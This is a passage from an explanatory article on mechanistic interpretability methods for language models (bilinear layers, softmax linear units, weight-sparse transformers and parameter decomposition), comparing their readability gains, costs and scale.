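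The change hurts performance only slightly. Trained on the same data, the small language model reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU version needed 6% less training to match the bilinear version's loss. When both versions trained for the same amount of time, the gap almost vanished. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the switch during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control model given the same extra training. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that the performance gap is larger in some settings.

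An exact formula can still be long. In the 33-million-parameter model, a single MLP layer has 3.1 million weights but about 67 million distinct coefficients for pairs of inputs. Adding layers makes the formula much longer, because two bilinear layers in a row give products of four inputs, and twelve give products of up to 4,096. At a width of 512, the table of four-way products for one output would have about 69 billion entries.

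*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) represents the full table for a deep network as a tree of smaller tables, one per layer, because building it whole can be impractical. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) uses a similar tree. Both trees save space, but a researcher who reads the tables layer by layer has to know what the vectors passing between them mean. In the language models, interpreting these vectors required learned features, as it does with ordinary MLP layers.

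### Softmax linear units: pushing features onto single neurons

In 2022, Anthropic tried to make the neurons themselves easier to read by changing the activation function to

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The softmax runs across the neurons of a layer, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. Take a layer of eight neurons and two inputs of equal length. If one neuron receives 4 and the rest 0, its output is about 3.5. If four neurons receive 2 each and the rest 0, each of the four outputs only 0.44. The layer therefore shrinks a feature spread over several neurons much more than a feature on one neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, hoped that this would make features more likely to line up with neurons.

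The function alone made neurons look much more readable, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization step after it restored ordinary performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters. To measure readability, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. A neuron passed if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The function raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

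The gain was especially useful in early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. For example, three neurons in those layers responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

But the normalization step can undo the suppression. It rescales each vector to a standard length, so in the eight-neuron example the spread-out feature ends up as strong as the concentrated one. Elhage and colleagues suspected that features were passing through as weak activations, which normalization then restored to full size for later layers. One of them checked a neuron for "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples. After normalization, its weak activations included many more unrelated words. The check was informal and not blinded.

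Elhage and colleagues took the fall and recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because models did worse when they could not spread features over neurons and recovered once they could. But the normalization step may also have helped in other ways. The team had added it to make training work better, and in a 16-layer model the step alone, without the new activation function, gave about half the gain in readable neurons.

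They later lost confidence in the measure too, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. In a SoLU model, Goodfire's test of setting weak activations to zero would have to come after the normalization step, which scales the hidden features back up.

### Weight-sparse transformers: cutting the connections

In an ordinary MLP layer, every neuron reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which almost all of these connections are missing (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

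Most of the models had eight layers and a width of 2,048, and all were trained on Python code. The team gave them a separate, dense bigram table so that the few remaining weights did not have to store which token usually follows which. Path expansion finds the same kind of table on the direct path of an attention-only model.

In a dense model, no dimension of the residual stream has a fixed role. Sparse weights change this because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Individual dimensions can therefore have their own meanings.

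To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at a chosen level. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. They fixed the removed nodes at their averages over the training data, a stricter test than using averages over the task's own examples.

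The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. They were enough to do the tasks, and removing only their nodes severely damaged performance. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer fires for either kind of mark.
2. A second neuron there is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
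3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
4. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. This carries the type of mark to the last position and raises the logit of the matching one.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task. The neurons' nonlinear activation function did not prevent a complete account of this behaviour.

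The circuit for nested lists showed that the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. However, this circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and the simplified description omits components with another 1,217.

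The team chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) samples more widely by testing weights one at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

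Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because hardware and training methods suit dense matrices, so the figure doesn't measure how much a model gains from dense connections. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its loss and its circuits. But Gao and colleagues could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that doing so remains difficult.

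Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on line endings in code, had a weaker effect.

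### Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights into mechanisms

A single matrix may contain many mechanisms, and one mechanism may involve several heads or neurons. Parameter decomposition therefore tries to divide a trained model's weights by mechanism, without changing the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for the parts: they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. An earlier version from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, but it needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together.

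Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a Goodfire paper, extended the approach to a small language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part of a matrix reads one direction, V_c, and writes another, U_c. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, and training pushes these estimates down while keeping the model's output close to the original.

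The output has to stay close to the original when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed, wholly or partly. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both count as important. To enforce this, training removes random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. The requirement rules out a trivial solution with a separate part for every training text, because the leftover parts would interfere with one another. It is also meant to avoid the memorization that can make a transcoder unfaithful.

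The model has four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of it except the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 parts available, 9,972 were live, meaning they mattered often enough to be counted, and about 205 were important at an average token. Each of the model's 12,288 neurons has weights in two matrices, so listing the MLP layers neuron by neuron would take 24,576 parts, before counting attention.

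The difference is larger in the second layer. It has 848 live parts, of which 386 belong to attention and 462 to the MLP layer, which has 3,072 neurons. Making up to eight times as many parts available did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders used more features whenever more were available. Linsefors, a coauthor of the paper, uses this kind of count to argue against superposition in MLP neurons.

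However, the count could miss rare mechanisms, because a part isn't counted as live if it matters for fewer than about one token in a million. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some parts did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

The decomposition is not very exact either. The original model's loss was 2.71, but it rose to 2.94 with only the important parts running at each token, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of "unimportant" parts changed the predictions moderately, but a search 16 times as long made them unrecognizable. Some of this may be harmless, since a long search can exploit interference that would almost never matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough.

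One prediction shows why they insist on such searches. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts on their own raise this to 0.895. One group of these parts carries the information that the princess is female, and another detects verbs like "lost", which often precede a pronoun. But when they removed the most harmful combination of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that survived this test much better needed 150 parts. So circuits may be too small if researchers have tested them only by removing everything else at once.

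One of the clearest results came from attention layers, which transcoders leave out. In one layer of the model, several heads attend mostly to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part that span the heads, so a single head was the wrong unit to study in this case. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, and no other query part had a similar effect.

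The method identifies which weights a prediction depends on and how strongly they influence one another on a given prompt. It doesn't yet explain how the activation function combines them, so the problem that stopped path expansion remains. The team nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

### Comparing gains, costs and scale

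| Approach | What became readable | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | The exact computation of one layer, given meaningful output directions | Slightly higher loss for the same data | 335 million parameters analysed, 1.1 billion converted |
| Softmax linear units | The strong activations of more neurons | Almost none with normalization, which may hide other features | 50 billion parameters |
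| Weight-sparse transformers | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Parameter decomposition | Which weights matter at each token, including across heads | Loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 when only those weights run | 67 million parameters |

The bilinear results are the cleanest test because only the activation function changed. Language models performed almost as well without it, and single layers could be written as exact formulas, but researchers still needed learned features to interpret them. Weight-sparse models, by contrast, kept the activation function, yet some of their behaviours could be explained down to individual weights.

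This suggests that tangled connections are the bigger obstacle, at least on narrow tasks with known answers. But besides removing connections, sparse training discourages features from sharing neurons and gives the dimensions of the residual stream fixed roles, and the experiments do not separate these effects. Softmax linear units changed only how features fit onto neurons. They are the only one of the four tested near production scale, where their benefit had shrunk to nine percentage points.
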